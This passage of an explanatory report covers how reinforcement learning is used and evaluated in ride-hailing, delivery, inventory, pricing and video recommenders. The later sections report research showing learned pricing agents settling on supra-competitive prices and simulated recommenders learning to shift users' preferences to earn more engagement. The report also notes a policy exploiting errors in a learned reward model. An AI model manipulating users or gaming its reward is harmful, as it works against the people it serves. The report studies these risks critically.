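*Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (Bright, Delarue and Lobel, 2022) proves that, in its model of a matching market, the ordinary comparison of treatment and control groups overstates a change's effect whenever the change pushes all kinds of demand in the same direction. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism* (2021), about a Lyft system that pays drivers to move, warns that simple estimates are sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. A test can also miss a real benefit. If a new matching system spreads drivers better across the city, riders in both groups find a car sooner and the difference between the groups shrinks.

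### Switching the whole city

The usual remedy is a switchback experiment, in which a whole city alternates between the old and new systems, so that all its riders are under the same system at any one time. The plants in BCOOLER's trial similarly alternated daily between controllers. The previous system still affects results in the hours just after each switch, because drivers are where it sent them.

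Suppose a city completes 100 rides an hour under the old system. After a switch to the new one, the number rises by 2 each hour until it reaches 106. After a switch back, it falls by 2 each hour until it reaches 100. The true gain is 6 rides an hour.

| Schedule | Average under new system | Average under old system | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch every hour | 102 | 100 | 2 |
| Switch every 3 hours | 104 | 102 | 2 |
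| Switch every 6 hours and ignore the first 2 hours of each period | 106 | 100 | 6 |

Lyft found that most measures needed two to three hours to settle, so a full measurement required periods longer than four hours. Longer periods allow fewer comparisons per week, so experiments take longer. Lyft also reversed the schedule in the second week so that it tested both systems at every hour of the week.

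DiDi switched between the two systems every three hours. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that one system's benefits may appear during the other's turn, which would make the gain look too small. Delayed harms would look too small for the same reason. Switching every few hours also cannot show whether drivers would quit after a few months because they earn too little under a new system.

### DoorDash's five choices

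The food-delivery company DoorDash gave its policy much less freedom. Wu, Hou and Xie (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*, kept the existing software that assigns orders to couriers. For each store, the policy only multiplies the weight which that software puts on fast delivery, by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. A low weight encourages batching, where one courier carries several orders. The reward is

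$$r = -(\alpha \times \text{delivery time} + \beta \times \text{extra courier time})$$

averaged over all deliveries in the region. Extra courier time is the time beyond a direct trip from store to customer. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.9 after seeing how different values changed the policy's choices, because that value avoided extreme batching and extreme speed.

In a two-week experiment, about 4,000 regions switched at random every two hours. The share of batched deliveries rose by 0.5 percentage points from 47.5 percent, and couriers' active time fell by about 1.3 seconds per delivery, from 19 minutes. Delivery times and lateness did not change significantly.

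DoorDash counts the saved courier time as lower cost. Spending less time on each delivery is good for couriers paid by the delivery but bad for those paid by the minute. Wu and colleagues report no figures on courier pay.

### Amazon's cash flow and the price of a shelf

Amazon's ordering policy decides how much of each product to buy. Customers who find a product out of stock often go elsewhere, but unsold stock ties up money. The weekly reward defined by Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, is

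$$r = \text{price} \times \min(\text{demand}, \text{stock}) - \text{unit cost} \times \text{units ordered}$$

If 14 people want a \$20 lamp and 10 are in stock, Amazon takes in \$200. If it orders 15 more at \$12 each, its reward that week is \$20. The order pays off in later weeks, so the policy maximizes total reward over time. The four customers who miss out count as lost sales, but the formula has no term for any lasting annoyance or for a supplier's trouble with irregular orders.

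The sales records show that 10 lamps were sold, although customers wanted 14. To train the policy on past data, the team estimated the unrecorded demand from how many people had viewed the product's page while the product was out of stock.

In a live trial, Amazon randomly divided 10,000 products between the learned policy and its production system for 26 weeks. Stock was about 12 percent lower under the learned policy, give or take 6 points, and revenue did not change significantly. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three later trials. In the first, stock fell by 15 percent but the reward did not measurably improve. In the other two, which used a policy trained with a different model of how deliveries arrive, the reward rose by 3.5 and 2.7 percent while stock increased. Lower stock alone is therefore poor evidence that the policy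 is working.

These policies treat each product separately, but the products share warehouses. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, 2024) handles this with an internal price for space, which no supplier or customer pays. Suppose stocking another lamp would earn \$3 and take up 2 cubic feet, while another chair would earn \$8 and take up 10. When space is free, the policy orders both. At \$1 per cubic foot, the lamp still earns \$1 but the chair loses \$2, so the policy orders only the lamp.

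This is the Lagrangian method that failed on YouTube's encoder, where each video needed its own exchange rate between quality and data. In a warehouse, a cubic foot is equally scarce whichever product fills it, so one price can serve all products. The price has to change with the season, and a neural network forecasts it. The price doesn't guarantee that stock will fit, because if the forecast is too low, the policy orders too much and the warehouse overfills. Eisenach and colleagues report no live trial. They tested the method on historical data with many invented capacity limits, because Amazon's records contain only one real sequence of limits.

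Alibaba's system has a smaller but clearer benefit. *DeepStock* (2026) reports that products spent one to two fewer days in storage in April 2025 than they would have under the old algorithm, with no detectable change in stockouts. The old algorithm was no longer running, so its result was calculated. Alibaba estimated the saving at 13.3 million yuan a year.

### How people supervise matching and ordering

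Uber discloses the most about supervision after launch. It retrains its model weekly, compares predicted values with drivers' actual results, and automatically reduces the model's influence when its accuracy drops. Staff also have dashboards and alerts for unusual behaviour. These checks can catch bad forecasts, but the model can still steer drivers away from a neighbourhood when its forecasts are accurate.

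Lyft chose a simple weighted sum instead of a neural network because it considered neural networks too opaque for a system as critical as matching. Azagirre and colleagues admit that people find it hard to trust an algorithm that changes itself. They also admit that an early version made a significant number of poor matches because it ignored some complexities of the marketplace. They don't say who could stop the learning after launch. DiDi's drivers can refuse a match, but Qin and colleagues say drivers seldom do because of the company's incentives.

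At DoorDash, the old software still enforces the rules on assignments, and the team monitored cancellations and customer experience as guardrail metrics. Wu and colleagues recommend also monitoring couriers' workload and setting criteria for withdrawing a policy, but they don't specify those criteria. Alibaba kept monitoring its inventory after the rollout, especially when it retrained the policy.

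### When the side effect is a higher price

A pricing system can harm people while working as its owner intended, because the extra money customers pay is the seller's reward. Competition normally limits this harm. In the hypothetical market below, two sellers each choose a price of \$8 or \$10, and the table shows the first seller's profit.

| | Rival charges \$8 | Rival charges \$10 |
|---|---|---|
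| First seller charges \$8 | \$40 | \$75 |
| First seller charges \$10 | \$20 | \$60 |

In a single round, each seller earns more by charging \$8 whatever its rival does, so both charge \$8 and earn \$40. If they compete repeatedly, each could keep the other's price at \$10 by threatening to retaliate. A seller that undercuts gains \$15 once, then loses \$20 in every round of retaliation.

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected long-run profit from each price in each situation. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how, when one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then slowly returned to high prices, a pattern that looked like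 a learned threat.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, an October 2026 replication, confirmed the high prices but cast doubt on whether the threat of retaliation sustained them. Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, but the best way of deviating, calculated against each partner's fixed strategy, raised profits by an average of 17.5 percent. The high prices lasted because the programs never tried it. Nor are threats necessary for high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) gets similar results from much simpler software that fits a faulty model of demand and charges whatever price looks best.

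There are good reasons to doubt that Q-learning does this in real markets. The simulated sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and at one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. A company could train its program in a simulator first, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which the cooperation broke down once the programs left their training environment. The 2026 replication found the same weakness, with 80 percent of the coordination disappearing when it paired programs that had trained separately. There is also little evidence that companies use Q-learning to set prices.

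The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 9 to 28 percent after stations adopted it, according to *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), which cites their 2020 working paper. The stations' algorithms are not known to use reinforcement learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) adds that margins rose only in markets with more than one station. Weaker competition is therefore a more likely explanation than software that was better at judging what drivers would pay, which should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

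US law offers customers little protection against pricing programs that arrive at high prices on their own. *Learning to Charge More* explains that this is generally lawful if the sellers never communicate, and that US court cases on algorithmic pricing up to then had rested on an agreement between people. In one, poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. Checking the software for threats would not be enough, since prices can rise without them. One proposal is for regulators to audit the data a pricing algorithm collects and test statistically whether its prices are consistent with a seller acting independently.

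## What are recommenders trained with reinforcement learning rewarded for?

Recommenders trained with reinforcement learning are rewarded mostly for engagement, meaning the time people spend watching and actions such as clicks, likes and purchases. Developers at Google and at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, found that engagement left out things they cared about, such as whether viewers were satisfied with what they watched and whether they came back months later. In much of the work they have published since 2019, the developers try to add these to the reward.

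A recommender can rank videos by the predicted chance of a click without reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) explains that this ranking ignores how one visit affects the next. Suppose 30 percent of people click on a video with a misleading thumbnail and 20 percent click on an introduction to astronomy. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, even if its viewers close the app in annoyance while the astronomy viewers watch five more videos. Reinforcement learning can credit the astronomy video with that later viewing, but it gives the same credit to a video that keeps people watching when they would rather stop.

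YouTube and Kuaishou have both published accounts of such recommenders in production, and Meta has published a large live experiment.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) describe YouTube's system in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. REINFORCE makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The state combines a summary of the user's viewing history with details such as the device and the time of day. The action is choosing one video from millions. The policy nominates videos, and a separate model ranks them alongside nominations from other programs.

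The recommender receives a reward only for recommended videos that the user clicks. The reward reflects what the user did and includes a share of the rewards from the next 4 to 10 hours. It covers less than a day, although the developers describe their aim as long-term satisfaction.

Most of the training records came from other recommenders, which causes a bias. In this invented example, the old system usually showed the worse of two videos.

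| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Average viewing time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Appearances in 100 records | 90 | 10 |
| Total minutes in the records | 450 | 100 |
| Chance of selection after uncorrected training | 82% | 18% |
| Weight on each record, if the new policy picks each video half the time | 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 | 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 |
| Total minutes after weighting | 250 | 500 |

Without a correction, the new policy prefers video A simply because the old system showed it so often. The correction multiplies each record's reward by

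$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of choosing video $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ is the old system's. Video B now has twice the total, so training moves towards it and eventually picks it every time.

YouTube had to train a second network to estimate $\beta$, because many recommenders had produced the records and some did not choose by probability. Rarely shown videos can get very large weights, and one lucky result can then dominate training, so the team capped the weight at about 20. When it raised the cap to about 150 in a test, viewing time fell by 0.52 percent.

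In a live experiment, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the old system's top picks. People watched 0.53 percent more videos, but their total viewing time didn't change significantly. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that users enjoyed themselves more, but it could equally mean that they gave up on videos sooner.

### Filling a page

YouTube shows many videos at once, and a policy trained to find the single best video puts nearly all its probability on that one. If the software draws $K$ videos from the policy, a video with probability $\pi$ appears at least once with probability

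$$\alpha = 1 - (1 - \pi)^K$$

Training on $\alpha$ instead of $\pi$ multiplies each update by $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$. With $K = 16$, a video with a 1 percent probability gets an update about 14 times as large. At 20 percent, the video already has a 97 percent chance of appearing, and the multiplier drops to 0.56. Training then pushes that video up less, which leaves more probability for other videos. The calculation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page.

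This change raised viewing time by 0.85 percent and lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16 percent. The team counted this as an improvement too, although the number of videos watched had risen in the previous experiment. Without a direct measure of satisfaction, the team could interpret either result as an improvement.

### SlateQ and the value of a set

Videos on the same page compete for the same click. SlateQ, which Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, takes this into account. A slate is the set of items on the page. Even 20 candidates make 1,140 possible slates of three, so learning a value for each slate separately is hopeless on YouTube. SlateQ learns a long-term value for each video and combines them:

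$$Q(s, A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s, A)\, \bar{Q}(s, i)$$

Here $P(i \mid s, A)$ is the chance that the user picks video $i$ from slate $A$, and $\bar{Q}(s,i)$ is the engagement expected from then on if the user picks it.

Suppose three videos have appeals of 5, 3 and 2 and long-term values of 4, 10 and 12 minutes. Choosing nothing has an appeal of 2 and a value of 0, and the chance of each choice is proportional to its appeal. A page with the two most appealing videos has an expected value of (5×4 + 3×10) ÷ 10 = 5 minutes. A page with the second and third has an expected value of (3×10 + 2×12) ÷ 7 = 7.7 minutes. Including the most appealing video lowers the page's value because it draws clicks away from videos with higher long-term value.

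YouTube's existing ranker used the engagement expected immediately after a click. In a three-week experiment on the homepage, Ie and colleagues replaced this with an estimate of long-term engagement and left the ranker's other predictions unchanged. Sessions had significantly more engagement time than with the old ranker. The experiment supports the claim that the old score missed later viewing, but engagement was both the reward and the measure of success. They don't report a launch.

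### Long-term value in Meta's auctions

Ad auctions normally rank each ad by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a conversion, such as a purchase or a subscription. This formula leaves out the ad's effect on what the person does over the following days. In *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) added that effect to Meta's ranking. Their system is separate from the Meta policy that adjusts bidding formulas.

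The reward is 1 for a conversion and 0 for anything else. A network estimates $Q$, the number of conversions to expect over about two weeks if the person sees a given ad now. The new score is

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{auction score} + \alpha \times Q$$

Meta set $\alpha$ to 0.96 so that the second term, long-term value, stayed below 8 percent of the total. The term is small despite the high $\alpha$ because auction scores are much larger numbers. In this invented example, long-term value decides the outcome only when the contest is close.

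| | Auction score | $Q$ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad X | 100 | 0.1 | 4.00 + 0.10 = 4.10 |
| Ad Y | 98 | 0.3 | 3.92 + 0.29 = 4.21 |
| Ad Z | 80 | 0.3 | 3.20 + 0.29 = 3.49 |

Y overtakes X, but Z stays last despite its high long-term value. The limit protects Meta's main source of revenue from a faulty estimate. Software also restricts the choice to ads eligible for that person.

Over six weeks, Meta compared two groups of about 40 million people each. Conversions rose by 4 to 10 percent while the number of ads shown stayed almost the same. Xu and colleagues call conversions a proxy for long-term engagement, but a purchase that the buyer regrets counts as much as any other.

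### Adding satisfaction to the reward

The recommender that YouTube described in 2019 treated watching a video to the end as a sign of success. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Google researchers Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) later compared how much of an item users finished with their ratings of it, from one to five, in more than two million viewing records. Users who finished the same share of an item gave it very different ratings, so engagement alone could not separate content they valued from content they merely finished.

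The paper, whose first version dates from 2021, doesn't name the platform, but it builds directly on YouTube's REINFORCE recommender. Only about 2 percent of people answer the surveys, so most recommendations have no rating. The team trained a network to predict the chance that a user would give an item four or five stars, and multiplied the engagement reward by that prediction. If the prediction fell below 0.75, the reward was zero.

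Suppose someone spends 30 minutes on a video with a predicted satisfaction of 0.7, and 10 minutes on another with 0.9. Multiplying time by satisfaction gives rewards of 21 and 9, so the less satisfying video still gets the higher reward. Adding the cutoff changes the rewards to 0 and 9. In live tests, both methods reduced unsatisfying engagement, but only the one with the cutoff significantly increased satisfying engagement.

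The team ran the experiment for more than a month:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissed recommendations | −3.03% |

Likes, dislikes and dismissals are the best evidence here because the satisfaction network used none of them. VMAF provided the same kind of evidence for YouTube's video encoder. Satisfied engagement, the team's headline measure, rose by 0.23 percent, but it relied on another model's predictions of survey answers. Christakopoulou and colleagues suspect that one of their design choices worked better partly because it resembled how they had trained that model.

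Surveys have gaps too. People seem more likely to answer about items they liked, so the team gave low ratings three to five times the weight in training. Each survey also asks about only one item, so it can miss the regret of someone who enjoyed every video in an evening but wishes they had gone to bed.

### Looking for early signs of a return visit

Another Google team wanted people to visit more often over several months, which is hard to reward directly. *PrefRec* (2022) notes that when a user starts visiting more often, nobody can tell which recommendation was responsible. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found that only 2.3 percent of 2 million infrequent visitors to a large platform became frequent visitors within five months.

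Instead, they looked for a surrogate, an early sign that predicts the later result. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) compares this to clinical trials that use an early measurement when the real outcome would take too long. Two of the best predictors were the variety of topics a person watched and the time between visits to the homepage. But among people with similar levels of activity, the model ranked a future frequent visitor above another user only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

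For variety, the team changed the reward $R$ to

$$R \times e^{5(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})}$$

where $D$ is the entropy of the person's topics over two weeks, a number that rises as viewing spreads more evenly over more topics. Suppose a user has watched eight football videos and two about cooking. Another football video has its reward multiplied by 0.88, a third cooking video by 1.5, and a first gardening video by 3.7. If nobody watches the gardening video, it still earns nothing.

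The second change multiplied a video's reward by 11 if the user soon returned to the homepage and watched something properly. In live experiments, both changes increased measures of how often people visited. These experiments are better evidence than the correlation in the logs, because variety could have been a side effect of visiting more.

Wang and colleagues assume that people return more often when their experience improves. But a habit that someone is trying to break would also produce more visits, and the reward would count those visits in the same way.

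### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

The most complete published fix is in the system that ranks YouTube's nominated videos. The system used to combine predictions, such as the chance of a click and the expected viewing time, in a hand-designed formula. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the formula's replacement, whose main reward is a measure of satisfaction with the videos watched, similar to the measure in the survey experiment.

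Earlier methods usually assumed that a user who left the page was worth nothing from then on. In fact, people often leave one YouTube page and come back through another. The new system therefore scores a video by how much a click adds:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times (\text{future reward after a click} - \text{future reward after leaving})$$

The two probabilities apply when the user looks at that video in the list. These numbers are invented.

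| | Video X | Video Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of leaving | 10% | 10% |
| Future reward after a click | 22 | 30 |
| Future reward after leaving | 20 | 20 |
| Score if leaving is worth 0 | 16.5 | 15 |
| Score under the new formula | 1.5 | 5 |

Video X gets more clicks, but its viewers would have been almost as well off leaving the page. When the team set the value of leaving to zero in a live test, the page's contribution rose 0.2 percent, but the main satisfaction measure for the whole platform fell 0.46 percent. The page had gained viewing that would otherwise have happened elsewhere on YouTube.

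The system also has secondary objectives. When the weights were fixed, a routine change to the network could upset the balance between objectives, and one such change moved a secondary measure by 13.15 percent. The software now recalculates the weights during training so that the combined score keeps a minimum correlation with each secondary objective, measured on videos it had promoted at random. After this, the same change moved the measure by 1.46 percent.

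YouTube's system enforces an outcome constraint through a prediction, as BCOOLER does. Wu and colleagues don't name the secondary objectives, and outsiders can't tell whether they protect viewers, creators or revenue. YouTube launched the system on the page where people watch videos, then on its homepage and in Shorts. The first version improved the main measure by 0.21 percent over the old formula.

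### Kuaishou's competing goals

Kuaishou wanted longer viewing without losing likes, follows and shares. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding all these signals together worked poorly. Every video produces some viewing time, but a user may watch dozens without liking one, so viewing time dominated the total. The team found that separate networks predicted the results slightly better than one network trained on the sum.

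The team also rejected the ordinary Lagrangian method, because the team would have had to search for several weights at once and train a policy for each combination. Instead, it trained one policy to get likes, another to get shares, and so on. It then trained the main policy to increase viewing time while keeping its choices close to those of the other policies. Staying close to a policy that gets many likes should preserve likes, but it doesn't set a minimum number. Kuaishou fully launched the method.

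Another short-video platform did combine users' reactions into a single weighted sum. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that the developers weighted each reaction according to how it related to the time users later spent in the app. This is less arbitrary than guessing the weights, but it makes a like or a comment a proxy for more time in the app.

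By 2025 Kuaishou's recommendation software had hundreds of competing goals spread over several stages. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by the company's OneRec team, presents a single model that replaces those stages and learns partly from a reward model. It handled about a quarter of requests and raised the time users spent in the two versions of the app by 0.54 and 1.24 percent. The filters that used to follow the recommender had limited viral videos from content farms, which mass-produce clips to attract views. The new reward left out this requirement, so users saw more of these videos, and the team changed the reward to suppress them.

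The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) instead suggests asking people outside the platform whether they regret their time on it.

Kuaishou instead based rewards on its users' behaviour in the app. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) warns that a policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model, and compares such a model with rewards taken directly from users' reactions. On the main app, the direct rewards increased time spent slightly more than the reward model did (0.299 percent against 0.269), but increased likes much less (2.4 percent against 6.6). Using real reactions avoids the reward model's errors, but those reactions are still proxies for what people want.

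### Other rewards from 2025 and 2026

Some newer work still equates satisfaction with activity. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform. A policy that accounted for later steps in a session produced 15.81 percent more "long watches" (views of at least ten seconds) than one that accounted only for the next step.

*SaFRO* (2026) makes a more specific fix for video search, where a click can look like success even when the user has to search again. It sets the reward to zero if the user rewrites the query, a fairly clear sign that the first results failed. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) uses questionnaire answers in training, much as Google did. In a seven-day test, reported satisfaction, viewing time and time in the app all rose. The paper describes this as sustained value for users, but seven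 days is too short to establish that.

### How developers check a recommender

Developers usually begin with offline estimates, which use past records to assess a policy without exposing users to a bad one. YouTube runs such a check on its ranking function before each new version goes into production. The estimates can depend heavily on a model of how users react. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), a policy for audio recommendations scored best on every estimate of long-term reward but somewhat lower than simpler methods on standard retrieval tests. Those long-term estimates relied on a model that predicted users' feedback, so an error in that model could favour the wrong policy.

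Training a new policy also requires records of unusual choices, and YouTube limits how it collects them. Chen and colleagues ruled out purely random recommendations because some would be inappropriate. Their system keeps the most probable videos and draws the rest of the page from other likely candidates. Serving these pages didn't measurably change viewing time, but training on the results, which came from 5 percent of users, raised it by 0.07 percent. The ranking function occasionally moves a random video to the top, choosing only from those already nominated. The team trains each version on about 1 percent of traffic.

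A live experiment comes next, and guardrail metrics should be able to stop a launch if its results are bad. Dislikes and dismissals could have served as guardrails in the satisfaction experiment, but Christakopoulou and colleagues present the results for these metrics as further benefits and don't say whether bad ones would have blocked the launch. The YouTube papers state which versions went into production after successful experiments, but not who reviewed the decision or what could reverse it.

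Unlike all of these, separate rules on content are action constraints, because software can refuse to show a forbidden video however high its score. They protect users only from material that someone has already identified, but Kuaishou's content farms show what can happen when a company removes a filter and relies on the reward instead.

### What an experiment of a few weeks can't detect

SlateQ's experiment lasted three weeks and Meta's lasted six. In Google's study of return visits, people who became frequent visitors typically took 14 weeks to become so. Losing interest could take as long, and a short test would miss it.

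Very small effects matter too. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a two-month Kuaishou test on 20 percent of users in which weekly retention rose by 0.021 percent. The developers consider that highly significant at their scale. Most experiments would not detect a harm of the same size. If ten successive updates each reduced satisfaction by 0.1 percent, each might pass a comparison with the previous version, but together they would reduce satisfaction by about 1 percent.

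A test on a small group also leaves out the effects of using the new policy for everyone. In YouTube's test of the log correction, almost all the training records still came from the old recommender. After launch, the policy learns from the results of its own choices, and creators start making whatever it promotes, which they have little reason to do while it reaches only a few viewers.

Running every test for a year would be slow and would leave many people with the worse version for longer. In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose estimating the long-term effect from short-term measures and users' characteristics. In the journal version, they report that this beat existing methods in two experiments on the Chinese app WeChat, each with more than a million users. The estimate still depends on early behaviour predicting later behaviour in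 the same way under the new policy, which could stop being true if the policy is trained to produce the early behaviour.

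## Have these recommenders changed or harmed their users?

Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning in a recommender changed people's tastes or political views, and outsiders lack the data to test it. In simulations, such systems learn to change their users, but only when the researchers designed the simulated users to be changeable. Experiments on real feeds show that ranking can shift attitudes a little, but they compared whole feeds or re-sorted posts, and none switched reinforcement learning on or off.

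### Why changing a taste can pay

Suppose a viewer has a 50 percent chance of watching a gardening video and a 30 percent chance of watching one about celebrity feuds. Seeing a feud video on the page makes the viewer curious, which raises the chance of watching the next one to 80 percent. The recommender must make two recommendations.

| Plan | First chance | Second chance | Expected views |
|---|---|---|---|
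| Gardening twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feuds twice | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A recommender that looks only one step ahead shows gardening, but one that adds up the views from both steps shows feuds, because changing the viewer earns more views in total than serving them well. If the second view counts for less than the first, the recommender chooses feuds only when the discount factor is above two thirds. Over ten recommendations, a factor of about 0.4 is enough for it to choose feuds. Without discounting, feuds then earn 7.5 views and gardening earns 5.

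If the subject were astronomy instead of the feuds, the numbers would be the same, though the viewer might be glad to have taken up a new interest. The reward counts only views, so it would be the same in both cases.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formally defines this behaviour. A policy exploits user tampering if it ever makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Recommending the astronomy videos also counts as tampering under this definition, so the term isn't limited to harmful recommendations.

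### Three simulations

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a simple Q-learning program on five simulated readers, each of whom received 30 political articles. The program chose between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" reader, for example, began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Articles from the opposing side raised readers' chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a maximum of 75 percent.

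The program used roughly the first quarter of the articles it showed left-wing readers to test their tastes. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It showed the centrist reader centrist articles, since nothing it did could polarize that reader. The same pattern appeared with extreme readers it had not been trained on.

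A simpler program that chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one earned about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative policy even though a harmless one did nearly as well. It also means a designer could have avoided the manipulation with little loss of reward.

The result depends on the rule that opposing articles polarize people. The researchers based this rule on a real experiment, but the wider evidence is mixed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites one large field experiment in which more content from the other side increased polarization and another in which such content reduced it.

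A program can change its audience without using reinforcement learning. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news site whose recommender was trained only to predict the next click. Each article in the top position raised interest in its topic among the type of user who saw it, and users who liked the top article visited more often. The researchers then ran 20 copies of the recommender side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Predictions improved faster than without this selection, but the audience also changed faster, and users' interests moved further from where they had started.

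Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, but they found that selection increased it. This matters because an obvious remedy for tampering is to make the program short-sighted, so that changing people earns it no extra reward. In a separate test, they trained a reinforcement learning program to maximize only its immediate reward. One action earned half a point more immediately, and the other added a full point to the next step's reward. Ordinary training produced the short-sighted choice, as intended, but selection among many copies often brought back the action that raised the later reward.

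Companies select in a similar way by hand when they test several versions of a recommender for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. A version that changes users' habits in the first week benefits from that change in later weeks, even if its own reward covers only a few hours. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each copy to a different simulated audience at every step, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small test but failed on the news site.

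Carroll measured such changes and tried to prevent them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users liked items that pointed the same way, and they gradually adopted tastes that the available items could satisfy. In two parts of the circle they chose more predictably, which made them more profitable to recommend to. The researchers valued the items that users chose in three ways, and higher is better in each row:

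| Taste used to value the chosen items | Short-sighted policy | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The taste the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary reinforcement learning policy produced the most engagement, but the items its users chose would have been worth nothing to them judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted policy pushed users in the same direction, but less. The penalized policy trained on all three rows equally, so its high scores in the lower two are expected. The loss of engagement was 30 percent, which Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would accept.

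Their method could work without asking users about their tastes. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated viewing records and used it to predict, before deployment, how a new policy would change people. The model overestimated the harmful policy's total score (8.91 instead of 6.33) but still ranked it below the penalized one. A company would still have to decide which changes to allow. A policy that holds people to their original tastes would fail someone who has since become interested in politics on their own.

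Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulating users would increase the recommender's reward, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like this. The other two simulations also used settings of this kind. Together, the three simulations are good evidence that training will find a way to increase reward by changing users if one exists, but they don't test how easily real people change. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of this manipulation happens in practice.

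### The YouTube radical

The best-known accusation against a real system came from The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). It follows Caleb Cain, a liberal college dropout who moved to the far right while watching YouTube and later turned against those views. Cain gave the newspaper a log of more than 12,000 videos. The article describes YouTube's REINFORCE recommender as "a kind of long-term addiction machine".

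Its main source on the technology was a February 2019 conference talk by Minmin Chen, one of the system's developers. The reporter found a recording with fewer than a thousand views and asked experts to explain it, according to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019). Chen said the launch had raised views across the site by nearly 1 percent and was YouTube's most successful in two years. She added, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". This resembles the theoretical worry, but she was contrasting it with recommending familiar content, so she may only have meant broadening users' tastes.

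REINFORCE seems to have launched too late to have caused Cain's radicalization. YouTube first recommended a far-right creator's self-help video to him in late 2014, and according to The New York Times his transformation was complete in November 2016. If REINFORCE was the best launch of the two years before February 2019, it went live in 2017 or later. The earlier changes that the newspaper describes, a switch from views to watch time in 2012 and new neural networks from 2015, fit the dates better. If REINFORCE affected Cain at all, it may have been in 2018, when YouTube began recommending left-wing creators whose videos helped to change his mind again.

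The published version of REINFORCE also based a recommendation's reward only on viewing in the next few hours, so changing a user's outlook over two years would have brought almost no direct reward. Selecting successful versions of the recommender could still have favoured such changes.

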